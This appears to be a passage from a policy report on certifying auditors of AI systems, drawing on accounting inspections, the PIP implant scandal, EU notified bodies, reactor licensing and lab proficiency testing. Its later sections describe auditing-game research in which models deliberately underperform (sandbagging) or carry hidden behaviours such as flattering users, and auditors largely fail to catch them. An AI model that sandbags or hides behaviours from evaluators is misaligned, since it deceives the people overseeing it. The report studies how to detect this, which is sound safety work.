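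Research on the register and inspections is more encouraging. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the 2002 Act. Compared with similar auditors that stayed, those that left had worse results in reviews by other accountants and had complied less well with PCAOB rules. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a warning that they might go out of business, which DeFond and Lennox take as a sign of stricter auditing.

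This suggests that the prospect of inspection drives some low-quality auditors out before an inspector visits them. The Act changed several things at once, so the study cannot establish how much of the effect came from inspection. Firms with only one or two listed clients might also have left, whatever their quality, to avoid filing a form and paying a fee.

Phillip Lamoreaux made a better comparison in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Some foreign governments, including China's, barred PCAOB inspectors at the time, so auditors of similar US-listed companies could be inspected in some countries but not others. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that clients might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences did not exist before the inspections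 began. Countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, but this is still fairly good evidence that auditors work more carefully when their work may be inspected.

Clients seem to value inspection as well. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff, in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (2017), made use of the PCAOB reaching different countries in different years. They found that non-US auditors gained roughly 4 to 6 per cent in market share over uninspected competitors once their inspection reports became public. A small specialist AI audit firm might therefore welcome inspections, since a published report would let it compete with better-known rivals.

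These studies measure changes in auditors' behaviour, not whether inspectors correctly identify the auditors who miss the most problems. Going-concern warnings are an imperfect measure of quality because an auditor can issue too many of them.

### What carries over to AI auditing

Several features of the PCAOB's system would work for AI audits almost unchanged. A regulator can keep a list of every audit and choose some at random to inspect, without letting auditors influence the choice. It can publish the serious findings. It can also require auditors to complete their working papers soon after the report. The PCAOB is shortening its limit from 45 days to 14, partly to leave less time for anyone to alter the papers. Illinois would first have to amend its law, which does not require AI auditors to keep working papers.

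The PCAOB's inspectors also have detailed accounting and auditing standards that describe what evidence is enough, so they can say when an auditor needed more. An AI regulator would lack such standards. Its inspector might think that three weeks of trying to draw out a dangerous capability was too short, but the auditor could reply that no standard requires more. The inspector would then have to rely on her own judgement, so she would need to be at least as skilled as the people she was inspecting.

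Another difficulty is that there may be too few frontier audits for a deficiency rate to be informative. The PCAOB can inspect 64 audits at one firm and learn something from the share that are deficient. If there were only ten frontier audits a year, and auditors generally did seriously deficient work in a fifth of them, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of a year with no deficient audit, which a regulator could easily mistake for success. The regulator would do better to examine each audit in depth, and perhaps repeat parts of it, than to publish percentages.

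A large profession also makes it easier to remove bad auditors. When the SEC suspended BF Borgers, the firm's clients had to find new auditors quickly, but they could approach other registered firms. If only three organisations could test a frontier model for biological risks and California removed one, developers might have no other tester available, and officials would know this when deciding whether to act.

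Inspection on this scale is also expensive. The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million, or roughly $500,000 for each listed-company audit it reviewed, though the budget also covered enforcement, standards and inspections of brokers' auditors. Because there are so few frontier audits, the $5 million to $10 million a year that California's agency expected to spend on its register might pay for a serious review of several, but its estimate did not include any reviews. The PCAOB would not inspect AI audits by the licensed accountants whom AB 1405 exempts from its competence rules either, because it inspects only audits of listed companies and brokers.

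## European product certifiers, from breast implants to the AI Act

The PCAOB's inspectors read an auditor's files after the audit. For medical devices and many other products, the European Union relies more on checks that private organisations, called notified bodies, carry out before sale. A member state assesses an organisation, designates it to certify certain kinds of product and notifies the European Commission, which lists it in a public database. The entry gives the body's name, address and identification number and the products its designation covers, but not the faults the body has found or missed.

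A manufacturer of a high-risk device chooses and pays a certifier, called a notified body. The body's certificate allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts this with the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration itself assesses whether a company may market a device. A European manufacturer can look for the most lenient notified body, and Californian legislative staff saw the same danger in SB 813.

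EU law already required certifiers to be competent when the system's best-known failure occurred. Directive 93/42, which then governed medical devices, required a notified body to have enough scientific staff with the experience and knowledge to assess the devices it certified. Each assessment team also had to include someone who had assessed the technology before.

### What TÜV Rheinland reviewed at PIP

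Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, appointed the German certification group TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the implants' design. PIP's file specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, and TÜV certified the design in March 2004.

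By then PIP had been using a cheap industrial gel for well over a year. French criminal investigators dated the substitution to October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Many of the implants that surgeons received did not contain the Nusil gel described in TÜV's certificate.

TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). The court, which relied on the German courts' account of the facts, added that TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 checks from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel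 when they learned that an audit was coming.

Inspectors from the French medical-products agency discovered the substitution when they visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. The company went into liquidation two weeks later. About 30,000 women in France had received its implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed. Tens of thousands of women in other countries were also affected.

### The manufacturer's fraud and the certifier's diligence

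The criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and found that TÜV was one of their victims. TÜV Rheinland emphasises this finding in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) and says that PIP systematically concealed the evidence. TÜV also says that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. But a certifier can be the victim of a fraud and still have been careless in missing it.

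PIP deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its computerised records but did not falsify the records of the approved gel. According to the Cour de cassation, the latter showed a sharp fall in purchases from 2002 and none in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed six tonnes of gel.

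TÜV argued that comparing the two figures was complex, because an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, work out which implants used it, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. This defence would be reasonable if the shortfall had been small, but it is much less convincing for a year with no purchases and very high production. An auditor who suspected that PIP was using old stock could have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

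A bookkeeper with no special knowledge of silicone might have found the discrepancy by comparing purchasing with production, and an auditor with an excellent science degree could have missed it by looking at them separately. The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that TÜV's auditing method was poor, but weak evidence that its staff lacked scientific expertise.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed in 2012, sought €40,000 from TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the Directive required of a notified body. The EU court replied in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and once they had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, they had to take all necessary steps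 to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when those people can claim compensation.

On its own, the duty to be alert could reward auditors for looking at less, because a certifier that never opens the purchasing records may not find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate. The German court rejected Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, but the French courts, which had more evidence about what the auditors had looked at, eventually decided against TÜV.

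The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision. The Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the Cour de cassation reasoned that TÜV's side should have investigated further because it had claimed to have checked PIP's raw-material records.

Two appeal courts then ruled against TÜV in 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held that the gap between gel purchases and implants called for unannounced checks, which would necessarily have exposed the deception. The Paris court limited TÜV's liability to the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

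In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV and its French subcontractor had failed in their duty of vigilance, but rejected the Aix court's dates for TÜV's liability. The Aix court had held TÜV liable for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, by its own reasoning, the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon.

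In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The order came more than 21 years after the audit at which TÜV should have noticed the gap. Lawsuits can compensate victims and may encourage certifiers to be careful, but they are far too slow to help a manufacturer or a patient judge which certifiers are competent.

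### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012 undercover reporters working with the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal-on-metal hip called the Changi TMH. They based its design on a hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), they presented the fake hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. At the time the EU had 78 notified bodies for medical devices.

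The investigation concluded that some of the bodies were more interested in attracting business than in protecting patients. The reporters went as far as South Korea in search of a certificate. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes an office in Seoul where an organisation was offering to certify medical products for the European market.

The database listed all the designated bodies in the same way, so the reporters could not have used it to learn which of them would object to a dangerous hip. In their own exercise, they could check each response against the problems that had led to the recall, which a competent reviewer who studied the file should have raised. The certifiers also believed they were dealing with a real customer, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual.

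How much the reporters learned about each body's technical competence depends on how far it got in its review. A salesperson can quote a price before any engineer has read the design file, so a friendly quotation shows that the body was eager for business but is weak evidence about its engineers' skill. A body that read the whole file and saw no serious problem would have failed a much more informative test. Counting both responses as failures would exaggerate what the reporters discovered about technical competence.

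The 14 bodies were also less than a fifth of the 78, and the reporters did not choose them at random. The bodies' responses cannot be used to estimate how many of the 78 were lenient, or how any of them would have handled a pacemaker. But a manufacturer needs only one certificate to sell throughout the EU, and a manufacturer with a defective hip implant would look for lenient bodies just as the reporters had. Even a small, unrepresentative sample could therefore expose a serious weakness in the system.

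### Making every certifier apply again

The Commission introduced its first reforms in 2013. National authorities now had to assess notified bodies together with experts from the Commission and other member states, so a government could no longer approve a local certifier on its own judgement alone. The Commission also recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers and told certifiers to check that the quantity of important raw materials matched the number of finished products, which would have revealed the mismatch at PIP.

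The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) made the reforms more demanding. Certifiers (notified bodies) must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. For devices in the highest class, such as breast implants, they must also check materials against finished products where appropriate. An authority must assess each certifier at least once a year and must sometimes watch its staff audit a manufacturer. Officials also review samples of the certifier's assessments of technical files.

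The Regulation is much more specific about staff than the old Directive was. Product reviewers generally need a relevant degree and four years' professional experience, including two with the kind of device or technology they will assess. Each notified body decides which employees meet the criteria and authorises them for particular tasks, and the authorities check how it does so. The Regulation does not require an independent examination, so a body could still approve an unsuitable reviewer with the right CV. However, it would have to explain why it had authorised that person for a particular type of device, such as hip implants.

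Observed audits come closer to testing skill, but they have the same weakness as the observation of ISO auditors, because the official watching does not usually know which faults are present. If PIP had hidden its gel well enough to deceive an auditor, it might have deceived the official too.

Existing certifiers had to apply again for designation under the new rules. Only about 20 had succeeded when the Regulation began to apply in May 2021, compared with 78 bodies under the old rules in 2012. The number had risen to about 50 by 2025, including TÜV Rheinland.

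The reforms may well have improved certification, but the smaller number of bodies is not evidence that they did. Some of the missing bodies probably expected to fail, but others may have merged or decided that the new work would cost too much, and British bodies lost their EU status when the United Kingdom left. Submitting another fictitious implant to a random selection of the new bodies would test more directly whether certification has improved.

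Strict entry requirements also created a shortage of certifiers. Manufacturers could not get new certificates in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. California could face the same problem if it made audits compulsory before enough organisations had passed a serious test. It would then have to choose between delaying the audits and lowering the standard for auditors.

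### Certifiers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies to assess some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These bodies may have to assess biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, especially if the developer has not fully applied official European standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the existing procedures for those products. For most other high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants, developers assess their own systems.

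The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as biometrics and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Member states can designate certifiers before then.

Article 31 requires those certifiers to be independent of the developers they assess and to have suitable procedures, resources and cybersecurity. They need enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant kinds of AI system, the data and computing involved, and the Act's requirements. They must also have enough expertise of their own to judge the work of any subcontractors they use.

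This wording is closer to the Directive that applied to TÜV than to the Regulation that replaced it.

| | Devices before 2013 | Devices under the 2017 Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough experience and knowledge to assess the devices | Generally a relevant degree and four years' experience | Enough experience and knowledge to assess the AI systems |
| Who assesses the certifier | Its member state | Its member state, with a joint European team | Its member state; other states and the Commission may object |
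| Officials watch audits | No EU requirement | Required | No EU requirement |
| Unannounced visits to the company | Optional | At least every five years | Not mentioned |

A certifier applying for designation under the AI Act can prove its competence with a certificate from a national accreditation body or with other documents. The national authority could ask it to assess a system with known faults, but Article 31 does not require this. The Commission must investigate if it has reason to doubt a certifier's competence, though such doubts may arise only after the certifier has missed something. It can also ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the designation.

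AI certifiers do have a better opportunity to examine the product itself. When they assess a system's technical documentation, they can obtain the training and test data, and if the developer's tests do not satisfy them, they must run their own adequate tests. As a last resort, they can ask for access to the trained model. A skilled certifier could use these powers to discover that a face-recognition system fails badly on older people, while a less skilled one might accept the developer's average accuracy without using them.

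### Who qualifies to evaluate a frontier model

Notified bodies do not check general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude before release. The developers of these models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. They can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, though Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

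The code requires developers to use qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The code's example of a reasonable search is a public call for applicants that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

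The code gives examples of the expertise that evaluation teams need. One is a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience. Another is three years' practical work in a field relevant to the risk. A third is having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used method for evaluating that risk. This is the best evidence of the three because other experts have at least had a chance to examine the work.

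The developer chooses an evaluator it judges to be qualified and explains the choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials can question the explanation, but the code does not require them to approve evaluators in advance or keep a list of them. An evaluator who looks for biological-weapons capabilities in a frontier model therefore faces a weaker formal check on entry than a notified body that certifies face-recognition software.

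The exception for unsuccessful searches makes this more important. A developer could avoid outside scrutiny by setting standards so high that it rejects every applicant, or get a quick evaluation by setting them low enough to accept the first, and could describe itself as careful in either case. The AI Office could make both tactics harder by asking the developer how many people applied and why it rejected any of them.

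interface's proposal that the AI Office accredit evaluators would give officials the first decision, but they would need evidence on which to base it. They could begin collecting some now. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when the developer's information is insufficient. If those experts found a dangerous capability that the developer's chosen evaluator had missed in the same version of the model, the AI Office would have evidence about that evaluator's skill that no CV could provide.

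## Testing skill by performance

Outside experts may discover what a developer's evaluator missed only after the developer has released the model. Two American systems routinely test skill without waiting for a failure. Reactor operators must handle staged emergencies before they get a licence, and clinical laboratories regularly analyse samples whose correct results the organisers already know. AI researchers have built similar tests, in which auditors examine models that contain flaws planted by the organisers.

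### How reactor operators qualify

Anyone who works the controls of an American nuclear reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), except trainees supervised by a licensed operator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses*, applicants must pass a written examination and an operating test. They must already have carried out at least five significant control manoeuvres, at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room.

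The written examination draws on 14 subjects, including reactor physics and emergency procedures. Candidates for a senior licence, which allows the holder to direct other operators, are tested on seven more. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* sets the pass mark at 80 per cent, and senior candidates must also score 70 per cent on the questions specific to their role. Candidates for an operator licence have six hours, more than twice as long as ISACA gives its AI audit candidates.

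The operating test has two parts. First, a new applicant carries out 15 jobs, most of them in the control room or a simulator and the rest elsewhere in the plant. The examiners decide in advance which steps are critical and what the result should be. An applicant fails a job if she doesn't achieve the result, or if time is critical and she takes too long. She may consult the plant's procedures, as she would at work, but should know certain emergency actions from memory. Out in the plant she cannot operate the equipment, so to close a valve she has to describe turning the wheel and what she would see and feel as the valve shut. She gets no credit for pointing at the valve and saying that it is closed.

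In the second part, applicants run a simulated plant as a crew, normally through two or three scenarios lasting between an hour and 90 minutes each. A technician introduces faults on the examiners' signal without alerting the applicants, and the examiners compare what each person does with a list of expected actions. An applicant remains responsible for a mistake that a colleague corrects. If she notices a colleague's mistake but does nothing about it, the examiners may conclude that she agreed with it.

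A written question can test whether an applicant knows what to do when a pump fails. In a simulator, examiners can also see whether she notices the failure while other alarms are sounding, and whether she tells the right person.

The plant's owner may write both tests and mark the written papers, subject to the NRC's approval. But the NRC's own examiners conduct and grade the operating test, which the NRC (1998) described as "the most performance-based aspect of the licensing process". An AI agency with few experts could likewise leave written examinations to bodies such as ISACA and reserve its own experts for watching candidates work.

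The NRC requires anyone at the plant who learns the contents of the test to sign a security agreement, and forbids them to coach the applicants. Plants must also consider whether the simulator has stored a recording of the test scenarios that an applicant could replay. An applicant who fails can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail a second time, and after two years for each failure after that.

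### Keeping the licence, and what the test misses

A licence lasts six years, covers one plant and ends when the operator leaves her employer. To keep it, she must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. She must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. If she works fewer, she needs 40 hours under supervision before she can resume her duties. Holders of ISACA's AI audit certificate, by comparison, can renew it without another examination.

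The employer normally runs the annual tests, so they are less independent than the first examination, although the NRC approves the programme and can give the tests itself. EY and KPMG also ran their own staff tests, and hundreds of people cheated. The NRC may waive the first examination for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, and it can accept an employer's account of how well that person worked.

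The simulator is realistic only for the normal conditions and accidents that its designers programmed. The applicant also knows that something will go wrong within 90 minutes, so the examiners learn little about how alert she would be at the end of a quiet night shift.

The examination depends on a detailed analysis of the operator's job, which the industry could do because its plants change slowly. The NRC says in interim guidance that its existing methods largely reflect the work at today's large light-water reactors and at research reactors, so companies with new designs need their own examination programmes. Frontier models and the work of auditing them change much faster than reactors.

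For a frontier developer's own staff, the simulator test may be a closer fit. An examiner could stage an alert that a model under evaluation had reached an outside server, then see who noticed it and how long they took to cut the connection. A regulator could define the critical step and the time limit fairly easily, even if it could not yet define a complete frontier audit.

### Laboratories that receive test samples

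Clinical laboratories in the United States must take part in proficiency testing. An approved programme sends them samples without revealing the contents, and they report what they find. About 36,000 laboratories had to enrol in January 2020, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires at least three rounds of bacteriology testing a year, with at least five samples in each. For mycobacteriology, the branch that covers tuberculosis, the Code sets a pass mark of 80 per cent for each round, and a laboratory that does not take part normally scores zero.

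A laboratory that fails a round must correct the problem and keep a record of the correction for two years. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance, for which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* provides sanctions. ACHC's *Mandatory Citations*, a guide from a laboratory accreditor, explains that regulators may first let the laboratory retrain its staff or get technical help. They need not allow this if patients are in immediate danger, if the laboratory cannot show that it has addressed the problem, or if it has a poor record.

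A sanction can be limited to the area where the failures occurred. A laboratory that repeatedly gets cholesterol results wrong may lose its certificate for cholesterol testing but continue to test for other things. An AI regulator could similarly stop a firm from auditing for biological risks while letting it continue to audit cybersecurity. This would be easier than banning the firm from all auditing when few others could replace it.

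Proficiency testing leaves out much of what a laboratory does. It is compulsory only for a limited list of tests, according to the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory. A laboratory that measures cholesterol by three methods has to enrol only its main one and must check the other two in other ways, according to a paper for a federal advisory committee published by the CDC.

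The laboratory also knows which samples are test samples, so it could give them to its best technician and run each one four times, while a junior handled the patients' specimens. The rules forbid this by requiring a laboratory to analyse test samples alongside patients' specimens and the same number of times, as the Wadsworth Center explains. But an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a technician had taken more care with them than usual. A laboratory might also send the samples to another laboratory to find out the answers, and Congress legislated on such referrals in 2012.

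A regulator could keep a laboratory from taking special care with test samples by having a cooperative doctor submit some of them under invented patients' names. This would cost more, and the laboratory might object to the deception, but the results would be better evidence of its ordinary work.

### Whether examination scores predict later work

A performance test is useful for licensing only if people who do well in it also tend to do well at work. Medicine offers some of the best evidence on this because it has many practitioners and keeps records of complaints. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec.

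The examination had 20 cases. In many of them, the candidate met an actor playing a patient while a trained doctor watched and filled in a checklist. The candidates had also taken a written examination of about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 problems in which they had to make the crucial decisions in a case. By March 2005, patients had made 1,116 complaints about these doctors, and regulators had investigated and upheld 696 of them.

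The table compares doctors whose scores were two standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between a mediocre candidate and a very good one. "No clear link" means the difference could easily have been due to chance.

| Part of the examinations | Upheld complaints of any kind, for the lower scorer | Upheld complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients (observed) | 38% more | 38% more |
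| Taking histories and examining patients (observed) | No clear link | No clear link |
| Diagnosis and management (written answers after a case) | No clear link | No clear link |
| Crucial decisions (written examination) | 51% more | 77% more |
| Multiple-choice questions (written examination) | 25% more | No clear link |

These results support practical testing only in part. Observing how candidates talked to patients improved the prediction of complaints, even after Tamblyn and colleagues took the decision-making score into account. But observing how they took histories and examined patients did not help, and the best predictor was a written exam.

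Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the decision-making paper did well because its writers concentrated on points where doctors often make mistakes that can harm patients. If they are right, examiners should give as much thought to which tasks they set as to whether candidates perform them in person. An observed AI audit could be very realistic and still be a poor test if most of the work was easy.

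Complaints are an imperfect measure of competence. Patients can tell when a doctor is rude but may never learn that she missed a diagnosis, which might explain why communication predicted complaints and skill in examining patients did not. Tamblyn and colleagues did not know how many patients each doctor saw. Only three or four of the 20 cases assessed communication, so those scores were not very reliable, and the true link between communication and complaints is probably stronger than the measured one. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the examination, helped pay for the study, and three of its staff co-wrote it.

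Even if the link is real, a doctor's communication score is a weak guide to whether that doctor will receive a complaint. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the top quarter, so a doctor in the bottom quarter would work for more than 23 years, on average, before receiving one. The study also can't show how well the examination kept out bad doctors, because nearly everyone in it eventually passed. The 52 who never passed got their licences while the new requirement was being introduced.

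Longer observation can also be informative. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) studied 9,340 US doctors whose training programmes had rated their professionalism and communication. Those rated below the target in their last year of training were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. An AI regulator could ask for similar ratings from people who had supervised an auditor's earlier work, though in a small field the supervisor may be a friend or a competitor.

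### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group prepares AI models with flaws it knows about, and another group tries to find the flaws without being told them. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025. It inspired a harder one later that year, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the later game, which was about models that hide what they can do. Such a model could pass a test for dangerous capabilities by deliberately doing badly on it. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were underperforming on purpose, and had to identify them and the tests on which they did so.

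In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read transcripts of their answers and use tools that examine a model's internal workings. They judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged all three sound models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further, which can bring out hidden abilities. They judged two of the five correctly.

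Someone who declared all five models sound without examining any would have been right about three but would have missed both dangerous ones. The team had prepared its methods beforehand and spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model, so haste or ignorance of the subject seems unlikely to explain its result. Simple methods had mostly worked in an easier practice game, although one model still went undetected.

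Taylor and colleagues point out that one team and ten models, including the five in the practice game, are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. The group that built the models was also trying to defeat the auditors, so the final game resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than an audit of an honest one whose model has an accidental fault.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used many more models, but its auditor was an AI system. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since overtaken, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

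The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised its success rate to 58 per cent, but another lowered it to 22.3 per cent. The agent was the same in every case, so the differences came from its tools.

The results also depended on which flaw was planted. The agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by conversation alone, but in only 37 when it also had reports from an automated testing program. For a behaviour in which the model deferred too readily to users, adding the reports raised the number from 17 to 41. An examination with a single planted flaw could easily rank two auditors in the wrong order.

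### Turning a game into an examination

Researchers built both games to study methods of auditing, and neither compares an auditor's score with the quality of that auditor's later work. A regulator would have to change either game substantially before using it to decide who may practise.

| | Sandbagging game | AuditBench | Qualifying examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | One team of people | An AI agent | The firm's usual team, with its AI tools |
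| Sound models included | Yes | No | Yes |
| False alarms | Count against the team | Do not count | Count against the team |
| Models after the test | Published | Published | Secret while still in use |

Publishing the models helps other researchers, and candidates could use them for practice. But a firm could train its own AI agent to recognise published models, so every sitting would need flaws that candidates had not seen. Examiners could keep a confidential collection of models and retire each one after a few uses. As in the licensing of reactor operators, people who know the answers should not coach candidates. That separation would be awkward because the best examiners in this field may also be the best teachers.

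The planted flaw can be harmless. For example, examiners could give a model an unexpected skill in an invented programming language and see whether the auditors found it. A harmless substitute might be easier or harder to find than a real cyberattack capability, so examiners would first need to compare the two using a few trusted teams. They could also plant faults outside the model, for example by leaving a copy of its weights on a poorly protected server or writing a safety report that did not match the test logs. Auditors also miss faults of this kind, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP, and they cost much less to prepare.

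**Access.** Candidates should have the same access to the model as they would in a real audit. If the law lets auditors question a model but not train it, an examination that allows training will overstate what they can achieve for a client. Examiners could run the test twice, first with the minimum access the law requires and then with more. If good teams failed the first test and passed the second, the legislature would have a strong reason to widen access. The two phases of the sandbagging game are only weak evidence that more access helps, because the team also had more time in the second phase.

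**False alarms.** Suppose an examination uses six models, three of them flawed. One firm flags all six, while a second flags only two, both of them flawed. If the examiners counted only the flawed models found, the first firm would score higher, although its report would be useless to a developer deciding which model to release.

Taylor and colleagues dealt with this by asking their team for the probability that each model was underperforming. To win, the team had to give at least 90 per cent for each underperforming model and no more than 50 per cent for each sound one. A referee also had to find the evidence behind each accusation clear enough, which made it hard to win by guessing.

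A regulator that wanted a finer score could take the gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 for a flawed model, 0 for a sound one), square it and average the results. Lower scores are better. If the first firm said 90 per cent for all six models, it would score 0.41. If the second said 90 per cent for the two flaws it found and 10 per cent for the other four models, it would score 0.14. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, better than the first firm. This rule treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad. For biological weapons, a regulator might reasonably give more weight to misses, or fail any team that missed a flaw the examiners had marked as critical.

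An auditor who uses AI agents at work should also have them in the examination. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover useful evidence without improving the agent's answers, because the agent underused the tool, was distracted by irrelevant results or failed to interpret the evidence. Testing the software separately from whoever uses it could therefore give the wrong impression of both.

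The test would measure a particular group of people using particular tools. If the two strongest testers left or the firm replaced its main AI agent, the old score would be much weaker evidence of the firm's skill. The regulator could tie the qualification to a named team and require a new test after a major change, just as an operator's licence ends when she leaves the plant.

Audit firms would be tempted to send their best people to the examination and others to the client, much as a laboratory might take special care with samples it knows are tests. Examiners could instead choose the candidates from the firm's staff list. A better but more expensive method would be to disguise the test as an ordinary job, as the reporters did with their fictitious hip implant. A cooperating developer would hire the firm to audit a model with a planted flaw, and only the developer and the regulator would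 know it was a test. Firms could agree to occasional disguised tests when they applied for designation.

Both games used adapted open models that were much less capable than today's frontier models, so a team could do well on them and still struggle with a newer one. An annual test on a recent model seems a sensible minimum, with an extra test whenever a new generation behaves very differently. The final sandbagging game took 240 person-hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work for a team of four, which is a small burden compared with an audit that lasts months. Building the models would probably cost the regulator more than taking the test would cost the firms.

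### When everyone fails, and whether the test works

Every candidate might fail an examination as hard as the sandbagging game. If the regulator lowered the pass mark until somebody qualified, it would have a list of auditors but would hide that none of them could reliably do the job. It could instead qualify people for the tasks they had passed and state publicly that nobody had yet qualified to detect deliberate underperformance. Officials would then know that a clean audit report did little to rule it out.

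Before relying on the examination, the regulator should try it on teams that ought to perform differently, such as the two hypothetical firms on California's register. If the compliance firm did as well as the four specialists, the examiners would have to find out whether the test was too easy, whether it was so short that luck decided the result, or whether the specialists were less skilled than expected.

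The harder task is to find out whether high scorers conduct better audits. Second teams could repeat a sample of real audits, and the regulator could compare the number of faults each firm had missed with its examination score. Tamblyn and colleagues had data on thousands of doctors and up to 12 years of complaints, but frontier auditing may never have more than a few dozen firms, and their techniques could change completely within two years. The regulator would therefore have to rely on close study of individual cases, asking whether anything in the examination could have revealed the weakness behind each missed fault.

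## When a register needs an examination or another check

A regulator deciding whether to pay for a test with planted faults needs to know how much the test would improve on a register of credentials. That depends on how many applicants are competent and how well the credential separates them from the rest.

### The chance that a listed auditor is competent

Let *p* be the share of applicants who are competent, *s* the share of competent applicants who hold a credential, and *f* the share of the other applicants who hold it. If a register lists everyone who holds the credential and nobody else, the probability that an auditor picked from it at random is competent is

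*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is the number of competent holders divided by the number of all holders.

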